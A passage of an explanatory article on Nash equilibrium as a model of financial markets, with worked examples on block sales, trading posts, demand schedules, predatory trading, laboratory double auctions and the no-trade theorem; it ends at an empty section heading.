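# Nash equilibrium as a model of financial markets, and its limits

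## What it means to treat a market as a game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had earlier developed a comparable idea, mainly for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Nash's version covers any number of players and any pattern of gains. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes how economists later used Nash's concept to analyse auctions and design markets.

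Financial economists apply the idea to trading fairly literally. Large investors choose when to sell, dealers choose what prices to quote, and people with private knowledge choose how aggressively to trade on it. Each choice changes what the others earn. If they have all correctly accounted for one another's choices, the resulting price is an equilibrium price. The model is appealing but makes strong assumptions, and how strong they are depends on what the modeller includes in the game.

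### The parts of the game

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) describes a finite game by its *players*, a finite list of *pure strategies* (complete plans of action) for each player, and a *payoff function* for each player, which gives that player's reward for every combination of strategies. A player may also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and payoff then means expected payoff.

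A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. Ties can happen, so there may be several. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $s_i$ for its strategy and $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's. Then $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i$,

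$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*).$$

Under Holt and Roth's announcement test, a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player would want to reconsider after all the players announced their strategies at the same moment. The definition covers only changes by one player at a time, so two players might still both do better by switching together.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix, or choose among their pure strategies at random. The proof takes any set of mixed strategies, one for each player, and shifts probability towards the pure strategies that would earn more than the current mix. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of strategies unchanged, which happens only when no player can do better by switching. The theorem does not rule out several equilibria, and this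 matters a good deal for prices.

To turn a market into a game, somebody has to decide who the players are, what orders they can send, what they know when they send them, and how the orders become a price. Kearns and Shi (2025), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Strategic Trading*, do this for traders who must each build a position in the same share over $T$ days. A strategy is a schedule of how many shares to hold after each day, ending at the target. What the traders want to keep down is the cost of *price impact*, the change in price that a trader's own order causes, together with the impact of everyone else's orders. If trader $j$ holds $a_j(t)$ shares after day $t$ and buys $a_j'(t)$ on that day, trader $i$'s cost is

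$$c_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_i'(t)\Big(\sum_j a_j'(t)+\kappa\sum_j a_j(t-1)\Big).$$

The first sum in the bracket is temporary impact, the rise in today's price caused by everyone who buys today. The second is permanent impact, the rise that remains from purchases on earlier days, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. Temporary impact gives traders a reason to avoid days when others are buying heavily, and permanent impact gives them a reason to buy before the others do.

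Other models treat different market participants as players. *Optimal Execution and Macroscopic Market Making* (2025) includes a game in which only the large traders are players. Smaller orders also move the price, but nobody chooses them strategically, and the dealers appear only through the price formula.

Models of private information usually have the same three types of participant as Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). An *informed trader* has private information about *fundamental value*, the expected discounted value of what an asset will pay its holder. *Noise traders* send orders that don't depend on such information, perhaps because they need cash or are mistaken. A *market maker* quotes prices and takes the other side of incoming orders. In the version in Kühn and Lorenz's *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games* (2023), the market maker sets the price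 after observing the total of the orders, but can't see which part came from the informed trader. The market maker therefore chooses the price, whereas Kearns and Shi use a fixed formula.

### Two funds, two blocks

Fund A and fund B must each sell one block of a share that stands at 100. Each sells its whole block either today or tomorrow, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A block lowers the price by 4 for good and by a further 2 on the day of sale. (Apart from scale, and with sales in place of purchases, this is Kearns and Shi's game with two traders, two days, one indivisible unit each and $\kappa = 2/3$.)

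If both funds sell on the same day, the price falls by 8 permanently and by another 4 for that day only, so each fund receives 88. If they sell on different days, the earlier seller receives 100 − 6 = 94. The later seller receives 90, because the first sale has permanently lowered the starting price to 96. The table gives A's receipts and then B's.

| | B sells today | B sells tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
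| **A sells today** | 88, 88 | 94, 90 |
| **A sells tomorrow** | 90, 94 | 88, 88 |

If B sells today, A gets 88 by selling today and 90 by waiting, so A should wait. If B sells tomorrow, A gets 94 by selling today and 88 by waiting, so A should sell today. B faces the same choice. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, one in which A sells first and one in which B does. Each fund would rather be first, but the game doesn't determine which one will be.

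There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let B sell today with probability $p$. A then expects $88p + 94(1-p) = 94 - 6p$ from selling today and $90p + 88(1-p) = 88 + 2p$ from waiting. A randomises only if these are equal, since otherwise it would choose the larger, so $p = 3/4$. By symmetry, A also sells today with probability 3/4. Each fund expects 89.5, less than even the 90 that the later seller gets in a pure equilibrium, because the funds sell on the same day with probability 5/8.

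A public coin toss would help the two funds. If heads meant "A first" and tails "B first", each fund would average 92, and neither would want to depart from the result. Kearns and Shi suggest that exchanges might make trading cheaper by providing a little coordination of this sort.

The game has no single equilibrium price. In either pure equilibrium, the price is 94 today and 90 tomorrow. In the mixed one, today's price is 88 with probability 9/16 (both sell), 94 with probability 6/16 (one sells) and 100 with probability 1/16 (neither does). An analyst who knew every number in the game and was certain that the funds were in equilibrium still could not say which of these prices would appear. The one firm prediction is that the price settles at 92 once both blocks are sold and the day-of-sale effects have faded, but this follows from arithmetic alone and would hold however the funds chose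 their days.

Some of this trouble comes from the blocks being indivisible. Let each fund split its block, with impact in proportion to the amount sold. If A sells a fraction $x$ today and B a fraction $y$, A receives

$$x\,\big(100-6(x+y)\big)+(1-x)\big(88+2(x+y)\big),$$

and A's best response works out at $x = 7/8 - y/2$. The two funds' best responses cross only once, at $x = y = 7/12$, with a price of 93 today and about 90.3 tomorrow. Equilibrium is also unique, with no randomising, in the much richer model of *High-Frequency Analysis of a Trading Game with Transient Price Impact* (2025), where traders have many dates to trade on and the impact of each trade decays exponentially. Having several equilibria is a feature of particular games, then, and one has to check case by case.

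### Private information and near misses

So far each fund knows everything about the game except the other's choice. Many trading models assume the same. *Transient impact from the Nash equilibrium of a permanent market impact game* (2022), for example, has two risk-neutral traders selling the same asset under complete information. Harsanyi extended Nash's concept to players with different private information. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a rule for what to do given each thing the player might have learned, and each rule is a best response to the others' rules. Models with private information usually assume a *common prior*, meaning that players' beliefs differ only because their information differs.

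Suppose an announcement tonight will move the share price up or down by 10, with even odds, and fund A already knows which. If the news is bad, A does better by selling today whatever B does (88 or 94, against 80 or 78 tomorrow). If it is good, A does better by waiting. B knows only the odds. If A follows this rule, B expects 91 from selling today and 89 from waiting, so B sells today. This is the only equilibrium, and A averages 94 to B's 91. Today's price is 88 when the news is bad and 94 when it is good, so an observer who understood A's rule could infer tonight's announcement from today's price.

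Real traders will at best get near an equilibrium. In an *approximate equilibrium*, no player can gain more than a small amount, ε, by deviating alone. In the original game, both funds selling today is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 2, since either would gain only 2 by waiting. A fund that found waiting a little risky might well sell today anyway. But if both funds sell today, today's price is 88, compared with 94 in the pure equilibria. Traders can therefore be close to their best payoffs while the price is considerably further from its equilibrium value.

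### Neighbouring ideas

Much of finance uses "equilibrium" to mean a *competitive equilibrium*, which is a set of prices at which supply equals demand when every trader treats prices as given. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2008) lists the assumptions of the standard model: traders are too small to affect prices, they do the best they can at the prices they face, supply equals demand, and everyone forecasts correctly. Unlike traders in a Nash equilibrium, who account for any effect their own orders have on prices, traders in a competitive equilibrium assume there is none.

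In the block sale, suppose the same two blocks are spread over thousands of small holders, each of whom ignores its own effect on the price. They will shift sales between the days until the price is the same on both, which happens at 91, with one and a half blocks sold today and half a block tomorrow. Two funds with divisible blocks sell less than that today, because each considers how its extra sales lower the price of its other shares. But *Order-Driven Markets are Almost Competitive* (Ritzberger, 2015) shows that when traders know their own preferences in every state of the world, a competitive equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which they submit ordinary market and limit orders.

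A *rational expectations equilibrium* is a competitive equilibrium in which traders also draw correct inferences from the price itself. Radner (1979) pointed out in *Rational Expectations Equilibrium* that this requires them to have a model of how prices depend on what everybody knew at the start. The bystander who sees a price of 88 and concludes that the news is bad reasons this way. But traders in this equilibrium use the price to learn about other people's orders while assuming that their own orders don't affect it. The economist Martin Hellwig called this a "schizophrenia" problem. *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition* (Kyle 1989) avoids it with a Nash equilibrium in which each trader chooses a demand schedule, an amount to buy at every possible price, and allows for how that schedule affects the price.

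*No arbitrage* requires much less. It means only that no combination of trades can make a profit in some circumstances without risking a loss in others. This condition concerns prices, not what traders want or expect others to do. Farmer and Geanakoplos cite the Black–Scholes formula for option prices as a famous result that economists can derive from it without describing traders' preferences. A Nash equilibrium can violate no arbitrage. In the pure equilibria of the block sale, the price is certain to fall from 94 to 90, so a small outsider could make a sure profit by selling borrowed shares today and buying them back tomorrow. These equilibria survive because the game has no such outsider. If enough outsiders could take part, their trades would narrow the gap between the two prices.

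*Market efficiency* also differs from Nash equilibrium. In finance, the term usually means informational efficiency, which in its strongest form makes the current price the best prediction of future prices. Farmer and Geanakoplos explain that the price of an asset with a finite life must then equal its fundamental value. (Allocative efficiency, a separate idea, means that no change in production and trades would make everyone better off.) The predictable fall from 94 to 90 is informationally inefficient, though both funds are playing best responses. Conversely, prices may be impossible to forecast in a market where some traders make serious mistakes. Evidence that prices are hard to predict is therefore not by itself evidence that traders are playing a Nash equilibrium.

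### Why expect equilibrium play

The definition does not explain how players would arrive at an equilibrium. Nash gave two answers in his doctoral thesis, and *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes and discusses both.

One argument for expecting a Nash equilibrium is that players reason their way to it. Suppose there is a single rational prediction of how the game will go, and every player can work it out. If the prediction were not an equilibrium, some player who knew it would do something else, and the prediction would be wrong. A market version of this argument, in Farmer and Geanakoplos, relies on *common knowledge* of the traders' rationality and circumstances, meaning that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The argument also requires that there be only one rational prediction. Eric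 van Damme, a speaker at the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues record, notes that having several equilibria is a problem for it. In the block sale, each fund can deduce that one of them should sell today and the other tomorrow, but neither can deduce which day it should sell. Only the mixed equilibrium treats the funds alike, and it leaves both worse off than either of the other equilibria would.

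Nash's other answer, the "mass action" interpretation, does not require traders to understand the game or reason about it. Members of large populations of traders meet at random to play the same game repeatedly, and they move towards strategies they notice have been doing well. If the proportions using each strategy settle down, which is not guaranteed, the strategies still in use must be the ones that do best against the rest. The population is then at an equilibrium, even though no individual trader randomizes. For the block sale, with both funds drawn from one pool, three quarters of sellers sell today at equilibrium. Selling today pays better than waiting if fewer sellers do it, and worse if more do. This interpretation assumes that the same situation recurs often enough, in a similar enough form, for traders to track how well each strategy performs.

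## When traders are large enough to move the price

Most theories of asset prices assume that traders take prices as given. This is reasonable for someone with a few hundred shares in a large company, who would gain almost nothing by thinking about price impact, but not for a fund with a whole block to sell. These theories may still describe the fund's market correctly if a Nash equilibrium among large traders gives the same prices as a competitive equilibrium among small ones. Sometimes the prices do match, but in some of those cases other outcomes differ.

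*Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) calculates the error a single investor makes by ignoring price impact. Suppose an asset's expected return is $\mu$ if the investor holds none of it, and each unit held lowers that return by $\Lambda$. Let $\gamma\sigma^2$ be the investor's risk aversion times the variance of the return. An investor who treats the return as given ends up holding $\mu/(\Lambda+\gamma\sigma^2)$. One who allows for price impact holds $\mu/(2\Lambda+\gamma\sigma^2)$, because buying one more unit also lowers the return on all the others. With $\mu=12$, $\gamma\sigma^2=2$ and $\Lambda=1$, the holdings are 4 and 3.

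The price taker may not even settle at 4 if they pick a holding using the latest return, see the return change, and pick again. With these numbers, the holdings go 6, 3, 4.5 and so on towards 4. If $\Lambda$ is 2, they alternate between 6 and 0 forever. Noguer i Alonso shows that for one asset, this process settles from any starting point only if $\Lambda$ is smaller than $\gamma\sigma^2$.

It can be hard to tell whether the traders in a published model can move the price. Kannai and Rosenmüller (2005), in *Strategic Behavior in Financial Markets*, complain that most papers on "strategic" trading in fact assume price taking. In one of their three examples, the assumption that traders treat the price and the interest rate as fixed appears in a remark some pages before the definition of equilibrium. Another example is a game, but it has infinitely many players, so no single player can move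 the price.

### Trading posts

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik described a simple market in 1977 in which every order affects the price. Each good has a trading post. Traders send money to the post if they want to buy and goods if they want to sell, and the price is the total money divided by the total quantity of goods. If other people send \$900 and 100 shares, the price is \$9. A newcomer who adds \$100 raises it to \$10 and gets 10 shares, while a price taker would have expected about 11. In a market a thousand times larger, the same \$100 would hardly change the price.

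The game always has an equilibrium in which nobody trades. If nobody else sends anything to a post, a trader who sends only money can't buy shares there, and one who sends only shares can't sell them. A trader who sends both only trades with themselves. Sending nothing is therefore a best response, however much everyone would gain from trade. A competitive equilibrium can't leave such gains unrealized, because by definition no trader wants to trade more at its prices.

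Amir, Sahi and colleagues (1990), in *A Strategic Market Game with Complete Markets*, avoid empty trading posts by having an outside agency put a tiny fixed amount on both sides of every post. They find an equilibrium, shrink the agency's contribution to zero, and keep whatever equilibrium remains in the limit. If every trader starts with some of every good, at least one such equilibrium has trade in all the goods except perhaps one. Kannai and Rosenmüller avoid empty posts in their own version of the game by requiring traders to sell everything they have of the good and buy back what they want to consume, borrowing from a central bank if necessary. They prove that a Nash equilibrium exists and that nobody goes bankrupt in it.

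In the model of Amir and colleagues, every pair of goods has a trading post, so traders can swap any good directly for any other. Prices at different posts can still be inconsistent with one another. In their first example, one unit of x buys two of z, one of z buys two of y, and one of y buys two of x. A trader who could make all three swaps at these prices would turn one unit of x into eight. These prices violate the no-arbitrage condition, even though every trader is playing a best response.

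This happens because all the orders go in at once, and nobody can trade goods they haven't received. One group of traders starts with three units of y and mostly wants z. They trade two units of y for each unit of z and end up with one unit of each. At the competitive prices, where every good trades one for one, they would end up with one unit of y and two of z. Trading y for x and then x for z would get them four units of z for each unit of y, but that takes a second round of trading, and the game has only one. Another group starts with one unit of every good and can use all three posts at once, so it doubles its holdings.

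The Nash equilibrium differs from the competitive one here because traders must pay in advance. Market size isn't the cause, because Amir and colleagues assume infinitely many traders of each type and nobody in the example can move a price. In the block sale, prices allowed arbitrage because the game had no outsiders to exploit it. Here the game includes traders who would exploit it, but they have run out of goods to pay with. As the modeller keeps adding copies of every trader, the Nash equilibria approach a competitive equilibrium, provided that prices stay consistent with one another and every trading post stays active in the limit.

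### Trading with demand schedules

Traders at a trading post commit their money before they know the price. On a stock exchange, traders can do better with limit orders, each of which sets the worst price the trader will accept. With enough limit orders, a trader can build a demand schedule, as in Kyle's 1989 model. Klemperer and Meyer studied the same kind of game that year for firms that choose supply schedules. A version without private information is short enough to solve here.

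Let $N$ identical traders start with different numbers of shares. Trader $i$ starts with $e_i$ and buys $x_i$ more at price $p$ (a negative $x_i$ is a sale). A share has expected value $v$, and the risk of holding $h$ shares costs the trader $\tfrac{a}{2}h^2$. Trader $i$'s payoff is

$$v(e_i+x_i)-p\,x_i-\tfrac{a}{2}(e_i+x_i)^2.$$

A price taker buys until the next share is worth exactly its price, so trader $i$ buys $x_i=(v-p)/a-e_i$ shares. Purchases and sales must cancel out, so the competitive price is $v-a\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average starting holding. At this price, every trader ends up holding $\bar e$ shares and bearing the same risk.

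Now let traders allow for their own price impact. Suppose each of the other traders buys $\beta$ fewer shares when the price rises by 1. To buy one more share, trader $i$ must then push the price up by $\lambda=1/\big((N-1)\beta\big)$, enough to persuade the others to give one up. Trader $i$'s best response satisfies

$$v-p-a(e_i+x_i)-\lambda x_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i=\frac{v-p-ae_i}{a+\lambda}.$$

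Trader $i$'s own demand therefore falls by $1/(a+\lambda)$ when the price rises by 1. The traders are identical, so this must equal $\beta$. Solving the two equations together gives $a\beta=(N-2)/(N-1)$, and therefore

$$x_i=\frac{N-2}{N-1}\left(\frac{v-p}{a}-e_i\right).$$

The term in brackets is the amount a price taker would buy. At every price, each trader wants the same fraction of that amount, so purchases and sales still balance at the competitive price. Buyers buy less, which on its own would lower the price, but sellers reduce their sales equally, which offsets the effect. Traders don't need to know each other's holdings, because each trader's schedule is a best response whatever the others hold.

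Suppose three traders hold 0, 30 and 60 shares, with $v=100$ and $a=0.1$. The price is 97 in both kinds of equilibrium. Price takers would move 30 shares from the largest holder to the trader with none, while strategic traders move only 15. The largest holder would sell 30 shares at 97, but trying to do so would push the price down to 95.50.

| Number of traders | Amount traded, as a fraction of the competitive amount | Gains from trade lost |
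|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 10 | 8/9 | 1.2% |
| 101 | 99/100 | 0.01% |

The losses shrink so fast because each trader ends up $1/(N-1)$ as far from the average holding as they started, and the cost of risk depends on the square of that distance. With only two traders, this fraction is 1, so neither trades in this model.

So a price that looks competitive doesn't show that traders are price takers. An analyst who applied competitive theory to the three-trader market would predict the price correctly but get the volume wrong by a factor of two. The analyst could notice the mistake from the volume only by knowing how much each trader held at the start and how much each disliked risk.

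The match between the prices also depends on the traders dealing only with one another. Suppose an outsider sells them $S$ shares whatever the price. Price takers would absorb the shares for a discount of $aS/N$. The strategic traders are now all on the buying side, so nothing offsets their holding back, and the discount is $(N-1)/(N-2)$ times as large. That is double for three traders, 12.5% more for ten and 1% more for 101. The competitive price is therefore least reliable when a few large traders have to absorb somebody else's order. (Private information would give the traders a further reason to hold back.)

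### Large orders spread over time

A fund with a big order usually spreads it over hours or days, and part of its price impact fades in the meantime. *High-Frequency Analysis of a Trading Game with Transient Price Impact* shows that, in equilibrium, such funds keep buying and selling back the same shares unless each order carries some extra cost of its own.

A simple case shows why, with one fund that must buy a unit and another that must sell one over five dates. The dates are so close together that price impact hardly fades between them, so each fund's own impact costs it about the same however it spreads its order. The seller therefore cares only about how the buyer moves the price. When both trade at the same moment, each gets a price halfway through the other's move. If the buyer buys its whole unit on the first date, the price rises by 1 and stays there. The seller would then gain 1/2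 per unit sold on the first date and 1 per unit sold later, so it could profit by buying on the first date and selling more on the second.

The buyer can prevent this only by making every date equally good for the seller. The buyer therefore has to sell its unit back on the second date, which takes the price from 1 to 0 and again gives the seller an average gain of 1/2. By the same reasoning, the buyer buys on the third date, sells on the fourth and buys on the fifth. The seller does the exact opposite. Each fund trades five units to change its position by one, and more frequent trading dates add reversals without making them smaller.

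*High-Frequency Analysis of a Trading Game with Transient Price Impact* then adds a cost proportional to the square of each order, which makes constant reversals expensive. As the trading dates get closer together, the strategies converge to a limit, which is the same however small the cost is. With no cost there is no limit, and the version in which funds can trade continuously generally has no equilibrium.

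Earlier work had shown that the continuous version has an equilibrium for all starting positions only if the modeller adds a charge on any block traded at the very start and another on any block traded at the very end. Each charge must be proportional to the square of the block, and with $n$ funds the coefficients must be exactly $(n-1)/2$ at the start and 1/2 at the end. The newer paper shows that these coefficients are what the small costs on individual orders add up to near the two ends of the trading period. Real funds always pay some cost to trade, so the missing equilibrium is mainly a warning for modellers. Leaving out a small cost usually makes a model's prediction slightly wrong, but here the model makes no prediction without it.

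### Trading ahead of a known order

Economists first built these games to study *predatory trading*, in which one trader exploits the price impact of another who has to unwind a position. To adapt the block sale example, suppose everyone knows that fund A must sell its block tomorrow, and that it would receive 94 if the rival did not trade. The rival starts with no position and can sell borrowed shares today and buy them back tomorrow or the day after, in any amounts. Each trade moves the price in proportion to its size.

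With the same price impact as before (4 permanent and 2 lasting only that day), the rival does best by selling 5/12 of a block today. It buys back most of this tomorrow, while A is selling, and the rest the day after. A receives 94.33, slightly more than without the rival. If all 6 of the impact is permanent, the rival sells 2/3 of a block today and buys back half of that on each of the next two days. A then receives 92. The rival's early sale always hurts A, while its purchases tomorrow help. A does better when more of the early sale's impact has worn off by tomorrow.

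Fiechtner and Blanchet (2026), in *Strategic Index Reconstitution*, find the same dependence in a much fuller model. When the list of companies in a share index changes, funds that track the index must buy the additions and sell the deletions, usually in the closing auction just before the change takes effect. Opportunistic traders in the model start buying before the announcement, based on their own beliefs about which companies will join. They adjust their positions after the announcement, then sell to the index funds on the day those funds trade. Each trader follows a rule that responds to prices and to the group's average holding, so a trader who considers deviating has to allow for the others' reactions, whereas some simpler models fix the rivals' schedules in advance.

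In a numerical example with five shares, adding more opportunists dampens the price swings around the day of the change and, unless the impact of the early purchases fades very slowly, makes the index funds' trading cheaper. Opportunists who disagree about which companies will join the index trade more with one another, but their disagreement doesn't affect the price as long as their average belief is the same. With many small opportunists, each can follow a schedule that ignores what the others are doing minute by minute, and the result is an approximate equilibrium. The gain from deviating shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows.

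The history of the S&P 500 index fits this picture reasonably well. Fiechtner and Blanchet cite estimates by Greenwood and Sammon of new members' average gains relative to the index. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, these gains fell from 4.94% to 1.02% around the announcement, and from 3.55% to 0.26% around the day of the change. Over the 100 trading days before the announcement, they rose from 9.60% to 18.68%, as one would expect if traders were buying earlier. Some of that rise may only reflect the addition of companies whose shares had already done well. The trade is also risky. According to Bloomberg reports that Fiechtner and Blanchet cite, two teams at the hedge fund Millennium made about \$3.7 billion from index changes in June 2026, after losing about \$900 million in early 2025.

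*Trading Before a Committed Rebalance* (Qureshi, 2026) shows that a fund should not always want the market to have the best possible forecast of its order, even if opportunists usually help. The motivating case is a fund that promises a multiple of an index's daily return. After a 1% rise in the index, a fund that promises twice the return must add about 2 cents of exposure for every dollar it manages, and one that promises minus three times the return must add about 12 cents. Anybody who watches the index can predict these orders.

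In the model, everyone sees the same public forecast of the order. The fund does part of its trading early, and other traders decide whether to pay a fixed cost to take part and build up an inventory for it. A better forecast never raises the fund's expected cost if the set of participants is fixed, but it can if traders choose whether to take part. Suppose nearly all the traders with low fixed costs already take part. News that the order will be larger than expected then brings in few extra shares, while news that it will be smaller drives many away. On average, the fund has fewer shares available to it, and this can outweigh what it gains by planning better.

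Qureshi also finds that some forecasts raise the fund's cost when there are infinitely many other traders, each of them tiny, but lower it when the other traders are few enough to take their own price impact into account. In those cases, a model that assumes traders are price takers would get the direction of the effect wrong. The paper doesn't estimate what it costs real traders to take part, so it can't show how often better forecasts do harm in practice.

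### Small markets in the laboratory

All of these models assume that traders play best responses. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set what each trader gains from a deal, calculate the competitive price, and see what people do. Vernon Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) reported ten experimental markets, run mostly with undergraduates. Each buyer got a card showing the most they could pay for a unit of an imaginary good, and each seller got one showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Traders called out bids and offers, and anyone could accept one. This is called a *double auction* because both buyers and sellers name prices. When trading stopped, Smith reopened the market with the same cards.

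In the first market, with eleven people on each side, the competitive price was \$2.00. The average price was \$1.80 in the first round and \$2.03 in the fifth. The typical distance of individual deals from the competitive price fell from 11.8% of that price to 3.5%. Eight of the ten markets moved strongly towards the competitive price. Smith concluded that a few traders were enough for this to happen, as long as they couldn't collude and every bid, offer and deal was public. Competitive theory usually assumes a very large number of traders.

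In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same minimum price of \$3.10, so a deal at the competitive price would have earned them nothing, and prices stayed about 20 cents above it. When Smith repeated the experiment with real money, including 5 cents for making any deal, every trade in the third round was at \$3.10. In the other, only sellers could name prices. Buyers who had overpaid in the first round then refused high offers, and the average price stayed below the competitive level until Smith let buyers bid as well.

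Gode and Sunder (1993) tested whether clever strategy explained the eight successes by replacing the people with "zero-intelligence" traders, computer programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that a program couldn't buy above its value or sell below its cost. The programs achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, and Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes mostly from its rules.

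Part of the explanation is that the gains from trade can be high even when some of the wrong people trade. With the restriction in place, every deal benefits at least one side and harms neither. Buyers with high values tend to bid high, so they usually get the goods. Most of the remaining mistakes involve people near the margin and reduce the gains only slightly. In Smith's first market, the possible gains came to \$7.50. If a buyer with a value of \$1.75 took the place of one with a value of \$2.25, the loss would be 50 cents, or about 7%.

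The random traders' prices never settle down, however, as Gjerstad and Shachat show in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a round is 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people. They also object to calling the one restriction a budget constraint imposed by the market. To enforce it, an exchange would have to know what the good was worth to each buyer and stop the buyer from bringing more money than that. They argue that it is an assumption about behaviour, namely that traders refuse deals that would make them worse off. Without it, random traders don't achieve efficient results. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the original results and finds that they depend heavily on a detail of the trading rules that earlier readers had overlooked.

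These criticisms suggest that traders' behavior helps explain the results, but not that Nash equilibrium does. Gjerstad and Shachat also report simulations of a simple learner that uses past bids, offers and deals to estimate how likely others are to accept a given price, then chooses the price with the highest expected profit. Its prices vary about as much as people's do, with a median standard deviation of 1.74, even though it doesn't model the other traders' strategies. Smith's results therefore don't show that people in his markets had found best responses to one another's strategies, just as they don't show that people were price takers.

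Smith's markets also differed from a stock market in that each trader's value for the good was printed on a card, and nobody could resell what they bought. Buyers therefore learned nothing from a seller's offer about what the good was worth to them. Someone buying a share isn't told what it is worth, and has to consider whether the seller knows something about it that they don't.

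## Why fully rational traders would hardly trade on information

Suppose a grain trader gets a private report, halfway through the season, that the harvest will be poor. The trader will want to buy grain futures before the price rises, but somebody has to sell them, and a careful seller will wonder why the trader wants them. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) start from a case like this in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* and prove that if traders are rational enough, and have no other reason to trade, the report won't lead to any trade.

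### The no-trade theorem

The theorem separates things that affect payoffs, such as the harvest, from signals, such as the report, which matter only for what they reveal about payoffs. It has four premises:

1. Before anyone receives a signal, the traders have already made every deal about the harvest that could benefit some of them without hurting others.
2. The traders are risk-averse, so nobody prefers a gamble to its average payoff for certain.
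3. They agree about what signals mean. Given any particular harvest, they all assign the same probability to each possible report.
4. When they trade, it is common knowledge that purchases match sales and that everyone finds the trade acceptable.

Every trader is therefore indifferent between trading and not trading. If they all strictly dislike risk, they don't trade. The theorem doesn't require a common prior, though accounts of it often list one in place of the third premise. Traders may disagree about how likely a poor harvest is, as long as they agree on how to interpret the report.

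Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the fourth premise with a one-dollar bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann wins if the harvest is poor, and Ben wins if it is good. One of five possible signals occurs, and each person learns only roughly which one. Both know the probabilities in this table.

| Signal | Probability with poor harvest | Probability with good harvest | Ann learns | Ben learns |
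|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes a poor harvest twice as likely as a good one. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes a good harvest twice as likely as a poor one. Each expects to win 33 cents from the other, so two naive people would bet. Even if Ann considers Ben's willingness to bet, it doesn't at first seem to be bad news, because his information would favour the bet whether the signal was 3 or 4.

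The bet fails once Ann and Ben each consider when the other would accept. At signal 1, Ben knows he would probably lose, so he refuses. If Ann learns "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the signal must therefore be 2, where Ben wins three times in four, so Ann should refuse whenever she learns "1 or 2". Ann also refuses at signal 5, so Ben should refuse whenever he learns "4 or 5", because Ann would accept only at signal 4, where she has the advantage. But then, when Ann learns "3 or 4", she can expect Ben to accept only at signal 3, where the odds are even. Her expected gain of 33 cents is gone, and if she and Ben dislike risk at all, both decline.

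At signal 3, Ann and Ben both liked the naive bet and each knew that the other did, but this was not common knowledge. Ann thought the signal might be 4. At 4, Ben would have thought it might be 5, and at 5 Ann would have refused the bet.

The general proof relies on a contract the traders could have signed before any signals arrived. If it is common knowledge that a trade is acceptable to everyone, some event must have happened that everyone can recognise and that guarantees the trade is acceptable. The traders could have agreed in advance to make the trade if that event happened and to do nothing otherwise. If one of them strictly gained from the trade, this contract would have made that trader better off and nobody worse off. Its terms may depend on the signals, but the traders can replace those terms with their average for each possible harvest. Risk-averse traders who agree about what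 the signals mean like the averaged contract at least as much. The averaged contract depends only on the harvest, benefits someone and hurts nobody. By the first premise, no such deal remained, so nobody can strictly gain from the trade.

*Learning and Belief Based Trade* points out that assuming Nash equilibrium instead of common knowledge also rules out trade based only on differences in belief, if players are risk-averse and have a common prior. The paper cautions that both common knowledge and Nash equilibrium may be too strong to assume when players are still learning how others behave.

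### What happens when a premise fails

The first premise fails whenever people need to trade for reasons other than information. A farmer wants to lock in a price for the crop, and a pension fund has to raise cash to pay pensions. Such needs keep arising, so one round of trading never meets them all. These trades also help people with private information hide, because a buyer who sees an offer to sell can't tell whether it comes from a farmer reducing risk or from someone who has read the crop report. Missing markets can also create a reason to trade, because when no contract covers a risk directly, a bet on something related may be a useful substitute.

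Even without risk aversion, the theorem leaves very little room for profit. If Ann and Ben were risk-neutral, they might bet at signal 3, but neither would expect to gain at even odds. People who enjoy risk would bet anyway. Some of them surely trade in financial markets, but a taste for gambling doesn't explain why anyone spends money on research.

The common knowledge premise seems the easiest to violate. Ann and Ben bet if they stop after one step of reasoning. Only a few more steps lead to the right answer, but each must also trust the other to take those steps. When they bet, at least one has made a mistake, since they can't both win 33 cents on average. Noise traders, like those in Kyle's 1985 model of insider trading, violate the premise more thoroughly, because they accept terms that a careful trader would refuse.

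For the premise about beliefs to fail, traders have to disagree about what the report means. Different opinions about the harvest aren't enough. If Ann had always thought a poor harvest more likely than Ben did, they would have bet on it already, and a report that they read in the same way would give them no reason to bet again. Milgrom and Stokey show that, assuming risk aversion and smooth preferences, news that everyone sees causes no further trade if and only if the traders agree about its relative likelihood under each pair of possible outcomes. Real traders plausibly fail this test, since analysts often draw opposite conclusions from the same company accounts.

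### Who pays for the information

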